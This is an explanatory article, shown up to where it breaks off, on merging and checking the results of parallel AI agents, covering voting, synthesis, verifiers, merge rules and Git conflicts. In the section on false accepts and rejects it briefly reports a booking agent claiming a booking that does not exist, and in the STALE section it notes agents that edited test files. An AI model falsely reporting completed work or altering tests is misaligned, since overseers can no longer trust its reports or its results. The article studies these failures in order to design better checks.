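# Combining and checking the results of parallel AI agents

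## What parallel agents produce and what must be done with it

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by repeatedly calling tools, such as a web search or a code interpreter, and reading what they return until it has a result. Developers now often run several agents at once, either to cover more material or to get several tries at a hard problem. This produces several results, some of which may be wrong, when the user wanted only one. The results then have to be turned into a single result, and that result has to be checked to decide whether anyone should rely on it.

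An orchestrator is an agent or program that assigns tasks to other agents, called subagents, and collects their results. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* describes a subagent as an isolated copy of the model that has its own context window (the text a model can take in at one time), does its task, and returns only the result. The orchestrator therefore usually sees a subagent's conclusion but little of how the subagent reached it.

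A candidate is one agent's proposed result, before anything has accepted it. A trajectory is the full record of the run behind it. Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, write a trajectory as

T = (q, r₁, a₁, o₁, …, rₘ, aₘ, oₘ, y)

where q is the task, each r is a stretch of reasoning, each a is a tool call, each o is what the tool returned, and y is the final output. The candidate is y alone. Other authors call the same record a transcript or a trace. The British government's AI Security Institute went through almost 6,400 of them from its own testing, because they hold detail on how agents behave and fail that an average pass rate lacks. Trajectories are also long: several together overflow a model's context window, so most methods of combining results work from the candidates only.

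### Redundant work and divided work

Parallel agents do redundant work when they all attempt the same task independently, and divided work when each does a different part of one task. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026), a guide to running many agents in the coding tool Claude Code, describes a pattern for each. The pattern for divided work is "fan-out-and-synthesize", in which the orchestrator splits a task into steps and gives each step an agent. The pattern for redundant work is a "tournament", in which the agents all attempt the same task by different approaches and a judging agent compares the results in pairs until one is left.

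Suppose an orchestrator asks five agents for a company's third-quarter revenue, and three return one figure while two return another. At most one figure is right, and averaging them would produce a number that no agent found, so the orchestrator has to choose one. If the agents had each written a draft report instead, the orchestrator could choose one draft or have a model write a sixth from the best of them, which is called synthesis.

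When agents each do part of a task, their results must be combined. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, 2025) gives the example of a request for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 share index. The system split the request among subagents and found the correct answers, while a single agent searching step by step did not. Picking the best of the subagents' lists would discard nearly all of the answer, so the orchestrator must join every list into one table. It also needs a rule for repeated names, since a repeated name may be a duplicate or a person with two board seats.

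Disagreement between redundant agents also warns that at least one is wrong. When agents divide the work, each part is done only once, so there is no other result to contradict a wrong entry. A missing part can be just as hard to notice. The example script in Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* sends one agent to each file of a web application to look for missing login checks. If an agent fails permanently, its slot in the results is empty, and the last line of the script drops empty slots. A reader could easily take the unaudited file for a clean one. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Multiagent orchestration* suggests an instruction that addresses this problem by having the run list any contract an agent cannot read as not covered.

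Agents can accidentally duplicate each other's work when a task is badly divided. Early versions of Anthropic's research system gave subagents short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others both investigated the supply chains of 2025. None of them examined what lay between the two topics.

### Selecting, merging, synthesising and verifying

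People use these four words loosely. The *Harness* guide, for example, describes a "synthesize" step that "merges" structured outputs, where the two words mean the same thing. The distinctions are useful because the four operations fail in different ways.

Selection methods, such as votes and tournaments, return one of several candidates unchanged. They always return one, even when all of them are wrong, and the result can never be better than the best candidate.

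Merging combines outputs by fixed rules, so the same inputs always give the same result (a deterministic merge). Joining lists and removing exact duplicates is a merge, and so is combining two sets of changes to a program with version control software. Merging doesn't check whether entries are true, so a false record in the right format can end up in the result.

In synthesis, a model called the aggregator writes a new result from several candidates. It can combine two half-right answers, which selection cannot do, but it can also introduce a mistake that none of the candidates contained.

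A verifier accepts or rejects a candidate result but doesn't produce one. Unlike selection, verification can reject every candidate. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes the usual loop, in which one agent generates an output and a verifier accepts it or sends it back with feedback, until the verifier accepts or the system reaches a limit on rounds.

A single technique can serve more than one of these purposes. Voting, for example, can be used to select one of five answers, or to verify a claim by having five reviewers vote on whether it is correct.

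The available mechanisms depend mostly on the kind of output. In the table below, a test suite is a set of programs that run code and check whether it behaves as its authors expect. A rubric is a written list of criteria, and a judge is a language model that scores an output, often against a rubric. A reviewer agent looks for errors in work it did not produce.

| Output | Combining several attempts | Assembling parts | Checking |
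|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | Vote, or choice or synthesis by a model | Seldom arises | Comparison with a known answer, reviewer agent |
| Table of records | Fixed rules, or synthesis | Fixed rules | Citation checks, reviewer agent |
| Code change | Selection by test suite or judge | Version-control merge | Test suite, reviewer agent |
| Long report | Synthesis, or selection by a judge | Synthesis | Rubric, citation checks, reviewer agent |
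| Proposed action | Selection of one | Fixed order of steps | Human approval before, inspection of the outcome after |

Majority voting needs candidates that can be identical, and Lee and colleagues rule it out for long reports and for questions whose answer is a set. Two agents that each list forty companies, for example, will rarely list the same forty. A model or a person has to handle long texts. In the writing tool Spiral, according to IT Brief New Zealand, subagents can write several drafts in parallel and score them against editorial principles and the user's voice. Code is unusual in having tools for both combining and checking results. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic aggiorna Projects* reports that in the September 2026 version of Claude Code's Projects feature, each parallel session works on its own branch and its own copy of the code, and overlapping edits appear as ordinary merge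 conflicts. Proposed actions leave the least room for error, because if two agents propose the same refund, it must not be issued twice.

The gain from synthesis for set-valued answers is less certain than the table may suggest. Lee and colleagues had the model GLM-4.7-Flash make eight attempts at each of 150 questions from DeepSearchQA, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) that gives credit only when the whole answer set is exactly right. Taking the attempt in which the model reported most confidence gave 35.33% correct, while having the model write one answer from all eight gave 46.00%. With another model, MiniMax-M2.5, taking the most confident attempt did slightly better, with 64.00% correct against 62.00% for synthesis. A two-point difference on 150 questions is weak evidence either way, but the large gain plainly does not hold for every model.

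### False accepts and false rejects

A verifier can err by accepting a wrong candidate (a false accept) or rejecting a correct one (a false reject).

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives examples of checks wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting an agent's work. A booking agent may report that it has booked a flight when the airline's database contains no reservation. A verifier that reads only the message will accept this, so it needs to check the database. An audit of the benchmark Terminal-Bench showed that a task could ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests assumed a specific location. An agent could write a working script, save it somewhere else, and fail.

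A less clear-cut case in the same article is that of Claude Opus 4.5, which solved a flight-booking problem through a loophole in the airline's policy. The test as written marked this as a failure. Anthropic considers the solution better for the customer, which would make the result a false reject, but the airline might well agree that it failed. Someone has to decide what counts as correct before a result can be called a false reject or a false accept. Without explicit criteria, verifiers tend to accept work they should reject. Anthropic warns that a verifier told only to check that the output is good will "rubber-stamp" it.

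The share of accepted work that is right depends on the share of candidates that are correct, as well as on the verifier's two error rates. The same verifier therefore gives much weaker assurance on harder tasks, where fewer candidates are correct. For example, suppose a verifier accepts 10% of wrong candidates and rejects 10% of correct ones. If 27% of candidates are correct, it accepts 24.3 correct ones and 7.3 wrong ones out of every hundred, so about 77% of what it accepts is right. If only 5% are correct, it accepts 4.5 correct ones and 9.5 wrong ones, and the figure falls to about 32%.

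### Pass@1 and Pass@K

Pass@1 is the chance that one attempt is correct. Pass@K is the chance that at least one of K attempts is correct. For a single task on which each attempt succeeds independently with probability p,

Pass@K = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

so Pass@K rises with every extra attempt. Over a whole benchmark it rises more slowly than the average p would suggest. On BrowseComp, a set of questions about facts that are hard to find on the web, GLM-4.7-Flash had a Pass@1 of about 27% in the tests by Lee and colleagues. Putting 0.27 into the formula with K = 8 gives 92%. The measured Pass@8 was 59%. The difference arises because p varies from question to question: the model can answer some questions on most attempts and others almost never, and eight tries at a question it almost never answers add little.

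Users would never see the 59% score, because computing Pass@K requires the answer key. Pass@K measures how often at least one attempt is correct, but it doesn't provide a way to pick that attempt. Lee and colleagues tested several methods that don't need the key on the same eight attempts. Majority voting scored 32.67%, choosing the attempt with the highest self-reported confidence scored 51.33%, and their own aggregator, an agent that searches through the trajectories before it answers, scored 56.00%. Voting closed about a sixth of the gap between one attempt's score and Pass@8, and the aggregator closed about nine tenths.

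Pass@K is an upper limit on accuracy for selection but not for synthesis, because an aggregator can assemble an answer that no single attempt contained. Lee and colleagues report one result above Pass@K, on a variant of BrowseComp with a fixed document collection. The aggregator was a stronger model than the one that made the attempts, so some of the gain may come from the aggregator's own ability.

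When a task is divided among agents, the combined result is fully correct only if every part is correct. If each of K independent parts is correct with probability p, the whole is correct with probability pᴷ. Ten subagents that are each right 95% of the time produce a fully correct result about 60% of the time. Anthropic uses the same formula, under the name pass^k, for the chance that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at a task. An agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts succeeds three times in a row about 42% of the time.

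### A real pipeline: Anthropic's Research system

The research system that Anthropic described in June 2025 combines most of these elements. It is a feature of the assistant Claude that searches the web and a user's connected documents and returns a report with citations. Each parallel agent does a different part of the work, and the orchestrator is also an agent, which Anthropic calls the lead agent.

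The lead agent first analyses the question and writes a plan. It saves the plan to external memory because the system cuts off the agent's context after 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and the plan might otherwise be lost.

The lead agent then creates subagents, typically three to five at a time. Each gets an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and the boundaries of its task. Anthropic wrote rules of thumb into the lead agent's instructions for how many agents and tool calls to use: one agent with three to ten tool calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents with ten to fifteen calls each for a comparison, and more than ten subagents for complex research. Before Anthropic added these rules, the system sometimes launched fifty subagents for a simple query.

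The subagents search independently. After each tool result, a subagent assesses what it found, looks for gaps and adjusts its next query. It returns its findings to the lead agent, which waits for every subagent to finish before continuing. One slow subagent can therefore delay the whole process, and the lead agent cannot redirect subagents while they are running.

The lead agent then synthesises the findings and decides whether they are enough. If not, it revises its strategy or creates more subagents, and the cycle repeats. Once it decides they are enough, the system passes the findings to a separate citation agent, which goes through the documents and the report to attach sources to claims. The user then receives the report.

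The lead agent writes the synthesis and decides when the research is complete. The published workflow has no independent verifier to reject a finding before it enters the report, though Anthropic did use a judge to evaluate the system during development. Findings can also lose detail as they pass through the lead agent, a problem Anthropic compares to the game of telephone. Anthropic suggests that subagents save their work to files and give the lead agent references to those files.

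Anthropic reported that this arrangement, with Claude Opus 4 leading Claude Sonnet 4 subagents, outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal evaluation. The evaluation compared whole systems, and the multi-agent system also uses far more tokens, so we can't tell from this figure how much the synthesis step contributed.

The 2025 post appears to remain the fullest public account of the feature. Anthropic's *When to use multi-agent systems (and when not to)*, from January 2026, briefly restates the design and links back to the post. Anthropic's help page, *Use research on Claude*, explains how to switch the feature on but not how it works.

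Anthropic has published a newer research pipeline, but for a different product. Claude Code's "/deep-research" command follows a script instead of having a lead agent decide each step. According to Anthropic, it searches from several angles in parallel, cross-checks the sources, votes on each claim, removes the claims that fail and writes a cited report from the rest. If the verifying agents cannot check a claim, for example because of a technical error, the report lists it as unverified rather than refuted. This pipeline adds the verification step missing from the 2025 description, but it may have lost follow-up searches. Balic, in *An autopsy of Claude Code's deep research*, a post on a software vendor's blog, had Claude Code extract the workflow from its own program file and concluded that it searches in only one wide pass.

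## Merging lists and records by fixed rules

When subagents each collect part of a table, ordinary code can join their results without calling a model and with almost no compute. This works only if the agents return their findings in a format that code can read, so the developer has to choose the format before the agents start.

The agents need a shared schema, which is a fixed list of fields with a format for each. If one agent writes "03/04/2026" and another writes "4 March 2026", no later rule can determine whether the dates match. The developer also has to choose a key, the field or combination of fields that identifies a record. For a table of board members at many companies, using company plus name as the key would keep one person's seats on two boards as separate records.

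The merge then takes every record that any agent returned and combines records with the same key into one. Where those records disagree on a field, the merge needs a rule: keep the larger number, prefer one source over another, keep both values, or leave the field open. Krishnamaneni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, treats merge rules as part of a workflow's "state contract", which also covers who may change a shared result and where an interrupted run can resume.

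### Arrival order and repeated delivery

Agents finish in an unpredictable order, and a system that retries a failed step may deliver the same result twice. Neither affects the outcome if the merge rule has three properties:

- Commutative: merge(a, b) = merge(b, a), so it doesn't matter which result comes first.
- Associative: merge(merge(a, b), c) = merge(a, merge(b, c)), so it doesn't matter how the system groups the results.
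- Idempotent: merge(a, a) = a, so merging a result with itself changes nothing.

Common rules differ in which of these they have.

| Rule | Commutative | Associative | Idempotent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set union | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adding to a counter | Yes | Yes | No |
| Appending to a list | No | Yes | No |
| Last write wins, by arrival | No | Yes | Yes |
| Last write wins, by unique timestamp | Yes | Yes | Yes |

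Suppose three agents audit different files and report 4, 7 and 2 missing login checks. A counter that adds these numbers reaches 13 whatever order the reports arrive in, but it reaches 20 if the second agent's report arrives twice. Appending the findings to a list also duplicates the findings of a repeated report, and the order of the list depends on the order in which the agents finish.

"Last write wins" keeps only the latest value. If "latest" means the last to arrive, a delayed second copy of an old result can overwrite a newer one, even though the rule is idempotent. Comparing timestamps fixes this, but the rule still discards all the other values. If two agents found different start dates for a director, the merged table would show one date and no sign that the agents disagreed.

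### Conflict-free replicated data types

Database researchers faced these problems long before anyone ran parallel agents. A large database often keeps copies, called replicas, on several machines, and each replica accepts changes without waiting for the others. In *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types*, Shapiro, Preguiça and colleagues (2011) worked out conditions that guarantee the replicas end up the same. They called a data type that meets these conditions a conflict-free replicated data type, or CRDT.

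In one version, each replica occasionally sends its whole state to another, which merges it into its own. The possible states must be ordered so that any two have a least upper bound, the smallest state that includes both. Merging must compute that bound, and an update may only move a state up in that order. For sets ordered by inclusion, the least upper bound is the union. Taking a least upper bound is commutative, associative and idempotent. Shapiro and colleagues state that if every update eventually reaches every replica and every operation finishes, replicas that have received the same updates hold equivalent states. The replicas never have to negotiate or undo a change.

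The same approach fixes the counter. Each process gets its own slot and increments only that slot. A merge takes the larger number in each slot, and the counter's value is the sum of the slots. In the audit example, the second agent's state is (0, 7, 0). Merging it a second time leaves the 7 unchanged, so the total stays at 13.

Removal is harder, because a union never loses anything. One solution is to keep a set of added elements and a set of removed ones, and show only those in the first set but not the second. This works only if each element is unique and is added only once. A director who left a board and later rejoined would therefore need a new identifier, or the old removal would hide the new appointment.

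A second version of CRDTs sends operations instead of whole states. Operations made at the same time must then commute, and the network must deliver each one exactly once, which is why a plain counter works in this version.

These guarantees concern agreement between replicas. If one replica adds an element while another removes it, a designer can let the addition win, let the removal win, or favour the replica with the highest network address. According to the paper, all three rules make the replicas converge. Which rule gives a sensible result depends on the application.

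### Reducers in agent frameworks

An orchestrator usually merges results in one place, so it rarely needs a full CRDT. But agent frameworks let developers attach a merge rule to each field. In LangGraph, a framework from the company LangChain, the steps of a workflow are called nodes and share a state. LangChain's *Graph API* documentation defines a reducer as a function that takes a field's current value and a node's update and returns the new value. Without a reducer, an update replaces the old value.

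That default applies to nodes that run one after another. If two parallel nodes write to the same field in the same step and the field has no reducer, LangGraph stops with an error. LangChain's *INVALID_CONCURRENT_GRAPH_UPDATE* page explains that LangGraph has no way to determine how to combine the values, and suggests adding a reducer such as Python's `operator.add`, which appends one list to another.

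Appending removes the error but keeps the weaknesses in the table above. An older guide, LangChain's *How to create branches for parallel node execution*, warns that updates from parallel nodes may not arrive in a consistent order, and advises storing a sort value with each output. For conversation messages, LangGraph has a better reducer, which adds new messages and updates existing ones by their identifier, so a message that arrives twice with the same identifier should appear only once.

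One newer feature makes associativity an explicit requirement. LangGraph can rebuild a field by replaying its past updates, sometimes in larger batches than the original ones. For this feature, which is still in beta, LangChain's *DeltaChannel* reference requires that

reducer(reducer(state, xs), ys) = reducer(state, xs + ys)

where xs and ys are batches of updates. Appending to a list satisfies this equation, so the requirement does not protect a developer against duplicates.

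Retries can also cause duplicates outside the shared state. After an interruption, LangGraph reruns the affected node from the start, so a node that had already added a database row may add it again. LangChain recommends making such actions idempotent, for example by checking for the row before writing it.

Other frameworks work similarly. Pydantic's *Joins & Reducers* documentation describes "join nodes" that wait for all parallel tasks to finish and combine their outputs with a reducer. In all of these frameworks, the developer has to supply a rule that suits the data, and appending seldom suits records.

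### An example: one company's board

Suppose an orchestrator asks three subagents for the directors of an imaginary company. Agent A reads the annual regulatory filing, agent B reads the board page of the company's website, and agent C reads later regulatory notices and the website's biographies. They return these records:

| Agent | Source and its date | Name | Status | Joined board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
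| A | Annual filing, 2 Mar 2026 | Maria Oduya | Serving | 1 May 2019 |
| A | Annual filing, 2 Mar 2026 | Peter Lindqvist | Serving | 12 Jan 2021 |
| A | Annual filing, 2 Mar 2026 | Helen Marsh | Serving | 3 Sep 2015 |
| B | Board page, 10 Sep 2026 | Maria Oduya | Serving | 1 May 2019 |
| B | Board page, 10 Sep 2026 | Peter Lindquist | Serving | 12 Jan 2021 |
| B | Board page, 10 Sep 2026 | Tomas Reyes | Serving | 1 Jul 2026 |
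| C | Regulatory notice, 6 Jul 2026 | Helen Marsh | Left 30 Jun 2026 | Not given |
| C | Biography page, 10 Sep 2026 | Tomas Reyes | Serving | 15 Jul 2026 |

The matching rule joins two records if their names are identical, ignoring titles, accents and capitalization. It also joins them if the names differ by one letter and the start dates agree, so it merges the records for Lindqvist and Lindquist.

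The merge applies the precedence rule to each field separately. Regulatory documents rank above the company's website. Between two sources of the same rank, the later one takes precedence. An empty field never overrides a filled one. If two sources have the same rank and date but different values, the merge keeps both values and marks the field as open.

| Name | Status | Joined board | Where the values came from |
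|---|---|---|---|
| Maria Oduya | Serving | 1 May 2019 | Annual filing; board page agrees |
| Peter Lindqvist | Serving | 12 Jan 2021 | Annual filing; board page spells the name differently |
| Helen Marsh | Left 30 Jun 2026 | 3 Sep 2015 | Status from the notice, start date from the filing |
| Tomas Reyes | Serving | Open: 1 or 15 Jul 2026 | Board page and biography page disagree |

A person or another agent reviews Reyes's start date, which the rule could not settle, and the Lindqvist match, which rested on similar names. The last column records provenance, the source of each value. Without it, the reviewer would have to repeat the search.

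Marsh's record came out right partly by luck. The notice of her departure had the same rank as the annual filing, so the rule chose the notice because it was newer. If agent C had found only a newspaper report that she had left, the older filing would have outranked it and the table would still list her as serving. Her absence from the board page would not have corrected the error, because a union treats a missing record as no information. For facts that change, it's safer to put date before rank, or at least to mark the field as open whenever a newer source disagrees with a higher-ranked one.

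Keeping every value that ties for the highest rank and date is commutative, associative and idempotent, so the three agents can report in any order. Order does affect name matching if the code compares each new record only with the first member of each group. Lindquist is one letter from both Lindqvist and Lundquist, but those two differ by two letters, so the groups depend on which name arrives first. Collecting all the records before matching them, and treating any chain of matches as one group, removes this dependence, but a long chain may join people who have little in common.

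### Errors in record matching

Record matching can wrongly join records of different people or things, or leave one person or thing split across several records. A false join is usually harder to spot. If a father and son with the same name have both served on a board, the merged record may combine the father's start date with the son's current role. That record looks complete, even though one of the two men is missing from the table. A false split inflates any count of directors, but it leaves two similar rows in the table, which a reader may notice.

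A matching rule that allows more differences in spelling leaves fewer duplicates but wrongly joins more records. An official identifier, such as a company's registration number, avoids most of this trade-off. Where none exists, the developer has to decide which error would do more harm. A duplicate on a meeting invitation list is a small nuisance, but joining two people in a check on who may sign a contract could be serious, so uncertain matches there should stay separate until someone has looked at them.

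### Fixed precedence and estimated reliability

The precedence rule in the board example requires the developer to know in advance which sources to trust. Another approach estimates each source's reliability from the data. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) considers patient records in which several observers had assessed the same patients and nobody knew the true answers. The method starts with a guess at each true answer, such as the observers' most common answer. It uses these guesses to estimate how often each observer makes each kind of mistake. It then recalculates the probability of each possible answer, giving more weight to observers who appear reliable, and repeats the two steps until the estimates settle.

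Fixed precedence always keeps the strongest source's value, but weighting sources by their accuracy lets enough weaker sources outvote it. Suppose a field has two possible values that are equally likely at the outset, and the sources make mistakes independently. A source that is right 90% of the time gives odds of 9 to 1 in favour of its value, and one that is right 60% of the time gives odds of 1.5 to 1. If three of the weaker sources contradict the strong one, their combined odds are 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1, so the strong source's value still has a 73% chance of being right. With six, the combined odds are 1.5⁶, or about 11.4 to 1, which is enough to outweigh the strong source.

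Estimating how reliable each source is requires many records that more than one source covers. Three agents and four directors are far too few, so a fixed ranking works better in that case. It is also easier to explain to someone who disputes a value.

Neither approach can detect a mistake that every source contains. If all three subagents had used a business directory that still listed Marsh, their records would have been identical, and the merge would have produced one row with no open fields. Estimation can even make the result worse when most sources copy from one another, because the method rates them as reliable when they agree often. Krishnamaneni recommends tracking which sources the agents share, because agreement may come from a single piece of flawed evidence. The same problem affects majority votes on a single answer.

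### Scoring collected tables

Benchmarks for collecting tables compare the result with a correct table, which involves many of the same steps as merging tables. *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has 200 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, that each require a table of facts from the web. One task asks for every concert on Taylor Swift's tours from 2010 to May 2025, and the correct table has 533 rows. The English tasks require about 940 separate facts on average, and the Chinese tasks about 2,000.

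Each task specifies the columns and a key, which for the concerts is the date. The scoring program first gives zero to any table with the wrong columns. A model then matches different spellings of the same name, and the program joins the agent's table to the correct one on the key. The program compares the cells using exact rules for some columns and a judge for others, such as venue names. Wong and colleagues found that the automatic scores agreed with human experts about 98% of the time on a sample of 200 responses.

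The benchmark reports three main scores. The success rate counts only perfect tables. Item F1 and row F1 give partial credit for correct cells and correct whole rows. Both combine precision P, the share of what the agent returned that is right, with recall R, the share of the correct table that the agent found:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

In the multi-agent runs, a main agent divided the task among subagents and combined what they returned. The results below are percentages. Model results are averages over four runs, and human results come from ten volunteers who each did two tasks alone.

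| System | Success rate | Row F1 | Item F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, one agent | 2.3 | 31.7 | 57.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, several agents | 3.6 | 38.5 | 62.2 |
| OpenAI o3, one agent | 4.5 | 34.0 | 52.6 |
| OpenAI o3, several agents | 5.1 | 37.8 | 57.3 |
| One person | 20.0 | 69.2 | 82.4 |

Using several agents raised both F1 scores for all seven models tested. It also led to much more searching, which may explain much of the gain. Claude Sonnet 4 made about 28 searches per task with several agents and 8 with one. A model also combined the agents' results, so the scores do not isolate the effect of any merge rule.

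The success rates are low partly because the tables are large. Even if every cell independently had a 99.9% chance of being right, a table of 940 cells would be perfect only about 39% of the time. The F1 scores are more informative for most purposes, since a table with one wrong venue is still useful.

These scores are from 2025 and are a poor guide to what current agents can do, because developers have since released much stronger models. Later papers still use the benchmark, including *WideSeek-R1* (2026) and *A-MapReduce* (2026). A harder variant, *DeepWideSearch* (2025), requires multi-step reasoning as well as collecting facts, and the agents tested on it averaged a success rate of 2.39%.

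In the original tests, recall was well below precision because the agents left out correct entries more often than they added wrong ones. Wong and colleagues traced part of this to agents that failed to break the question into searches that covered all of it. A merge rule cannot add a row that no agent found, so the orchestrator needs a separate check for completeness, such as comparing the number of directors in the table with the number stated in the company's filing.

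## Merging code changes made in parallel

Version control software also merges by fixed rules, but it compares lines of text because code has no key fields for matching records. Most projects use Git, which stores the history of the code as a series of snapshots called commits. A branch is a separate line of commits, so an agent can work on its own branch without affecting the main branch, which holds the agreed version. When the work is ready, the agent or a developer opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the branch into main.

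### Worktrees and the three-way merge

Agents that edit the same folder interfere with each other. If one runs its tests while another is halfway through an edit, it can't tell whose code caused a failure. Git's worktree feature gives each agent its own folder and branch, all sharing one repository history. Worktrees separate only files, so agents whose tests write to the same database can still interfere with each other.

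Separate folders postpone conflicts until the branches come together. Git then performs a three-way merge, which compares the two branches with their merge base, the most recent commit that both share. For each region of a file, if O is the text in the merge base and A and B are the texts on the two branches, the rule is:

- If A = O, take B.
- If B = O, take A.
- If A = B, take that text.
- If all three differ, report a textual conflict.

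The table applies this rule to four settings in separate parts of a file.

| Setting | Merge base | Agent A | Agent B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout in seconds | 30 | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| Retries | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Cache size | 100 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Log level | Info | Debug | Error | Conflict |

Without the merge base, Git could not determine whether 30 or 60 was the new timeout. After a conflict, Git writes both versions into the file between markers, and a person or an agent has to choose one or write a replacement. Git also reports a conflict if one branch changes a file that the other deletes, or if both add different files with the same name.

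The rule ignores what the code means, so it can report a conflict between compatible changes. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which two agents each had to add an optional parameter to the same function. A programmer would keep both parameters, but the rule reports a conflict because the two changes affect the same lines.

### Textual, build and semantic conflicts

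Git can also combine incompatible changes without reporting a conflict. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) divides conflicts into three layers. A textual conflict stops the merge. A build conflict occurs when Git merges the text but the combined program does not compile. For example, one agent may change a function to require an extra input, while another adds a call to it without that input. A semantic conflict occurs when the program compiles but the two changes rely on contradictory assumptions.

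The boundary between build and semantic conflicts depends on the programming language. Python has no compiler that would reject the outdated call, so the error appears only when that line runs. Finding it usually takes a test that runs the line.

### How often agents' changes conflict textually

Textual conflicts are the easiest to count, because anyone with the two branches can repeat the merge. *AGENTICFLICT* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) simulated merging 107,026 pull requests by five coding agents into their target branches. Git reported conflicts in 27.67% of the pull requests. Half of those with conflicts had them in no more than two files, but a few very large ones raised the average to more than four.

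Larger pull requests conflicted more often, up to a point. Ogenrwot and Businge sorted the pull requests into ten groups by the number of lines added and deleted. About 9.9% conflicted in a group with a median of 2 changed lines, and nearly 30% in one with a median of 25. The rate levelled off at 32–33% for medians between 46 and 185 lines, and was slightly lower for the largest pull requests.

The 27.67% conflict rate covers only unmerged pull requests, about 15% of the 932,791 in the source dataset. Ogenrwot and Businge excluded merged pull requests because Git does not preserve conflicts resolved before a merge, so they could not reliably reconstruct them. Developers sometimes abandon a pull request because of a conflict, so the unmerged group probably conflicts more than agent work in general. The rate also counts conflicts with any change on the target branch, including changes by people.

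Xu and colleagues instead merged pairs of agent pull requests that were open at the same time. Of the 33,596 pull requests they examined, 79.4% overlapped with another pull request from the same agent or a different one. They sampled one pair per repository (a project's code and history) and could replay 716 merges. Pairs from the same product, such as OpenAI's Codex, conflicted 19.8% of the time, compared with 41.7% for pairs from different products.

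The pairs came from different projects, so this doesn't establish that mixing products causes conflicts. Subramanian, Xu and Karthik (2026), in *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents*, compared both kinds of pair within the same 60 repositories. The conflict rates were 28.3% for the same product and 43.3% for different ones, a difference that could plausibly be chance (p = 0.078). They also replayed merges between pull requests that developers eventually accepted, which partly fills the gap in the first dataset.

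| What Git merged | Merges | Textual conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| An unmerged pull request and its target branch | 107,026 | 27.67% |
| Two open pull requests, same product | 601 | 19.8% |
| Two open pull requests, different products | 115 | 41.7% |
| Two accepted pull requests that changed a source file in common | 5,936 | 21.1% |

Many textual conflicts have a simple resolution. In a pilot of 162 conflicts, Subramanian and colleagues compared three fixed choices with the code that each project eventually kept. Always taking the later pull request's version would have matched 49.6% of the conflicting regions they could trace, always taking the earlier one's would have matched 28.4%, and always keeping both would have matched 12.8%. For 23.8% of the regions, none of the three matched.

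### Changes that pass alone but fail together

Two changes that are each correct can cause a semantic conflict when combined. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) introduces STALE, a benchmark for such cases, and gives the example of a service that stores prices in a database. Agent A adds a cache, which keeps recently read prices to avoid repeated database lookups. It also changes the existing update function to remove a price from the cache whenever that price changes. Agent B adds a function that updates many prices at once by writing directly to the database. B cannot see the cache, so its function leaves old prices there.

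Git merges the two changes without a conflict because they are in different regions. The merged program then behaves like this:

| Step | Price in database | Price in cache | Price returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the price | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Set it to 80 by bulk update | 80 | 100 | None |
| Read the price again | 80 | 100 | 100 |

The last read should return 80. After agent A's change, every price update must clear the cached value, but agent B's function does not clear it.

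STALE measures interference by running one set of tests three times: with each change alone and with both. If F_A and F_B are the sets of tests that fail with each change alone, and F_AB is the set that fails with both, then

interference = |F_AB \ (F_A ∪ F_B)|

Interference is the number of tests that pass with either change alone but fail with both. Several tests can detect the same defect, so an interference of three does not necessarily mean three defects. Xia and colleagues analyse a pair of changes only if each one passes the tests for its own task.

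Xia and colleagues' first procedure produced false interference because it used unequal test sets. It ran only task A's tests on change A alone and only task B's tests on change B alone, but ran both sets on the merged code. If change B broke one of task A's tests by itself, the failure first appeared after the merge and looked like an interaction. Agents had also edited some test files, which added to the problem. The researchers then discarded those edits and ran the full test set every time.

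With the corrected procedure, agents carried out tasks from 417 pairs of reviewed pull requests to Django, a framework for building websites. Only 1 of 834 runs showed interference. A second set of tasks was constructed around 12 existing helper functions in Django. A script renamed a helper, gave it a new required input or changed what it returned, while an agent wrote code that used the old version. In this set, 105 of 108 runs showed interference. Giving the agent a short, accurate message about the other change recovered 89 of 108 runs.

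These results are consistent. The constructed tasks measure how often an agent's code fails when another change breaks something that code relies on and the agent isn't told. The reviewed pairs show that such breaks are rare in tasks taken from accepted work. The agents wrote new code for those tasks, but developers had already shaped the tasks into compatible pieces during development and review, and Xia and colleagues had dropped pairs whose original changes conflicted textually. Neither result shows how often such breaks occur between parallel agents whose work nobody has reviewed.

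The definition of interference may also lead to an undercount among the reviewed pairs. A test for a new feature fails when only the other change is present, because that version lacks the feature. The formula therefore excludes the test even if the merge breaks the feature. In the price example, a test that calls the bulk update fails with the caching change alone, so the formula, applied strictly, would miss the wrong price.

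The messages were also better than a real system could usually provide. Xia and colleagues generated them from the scripts that made the changes, so each message was complete and described finished work. An agent partway through a task could report only its plans or unfinished code.

### Paired agents in CooperBench

CooperBench tests whether agents can avoid these problems by talking to each other. It has 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two agents start from the same code and each implement one feature in a separate environment. They can message each other at any time. Programmers wrote the features and tests, and checked that a single program could satisfy all of them. If Git cannot merge the agents' changes, the benchmark tries keeping both sides of each conflict and then uses a small model to resolve simple conflicts. The pair succeeds only if the merged code passes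 the tests for both features.

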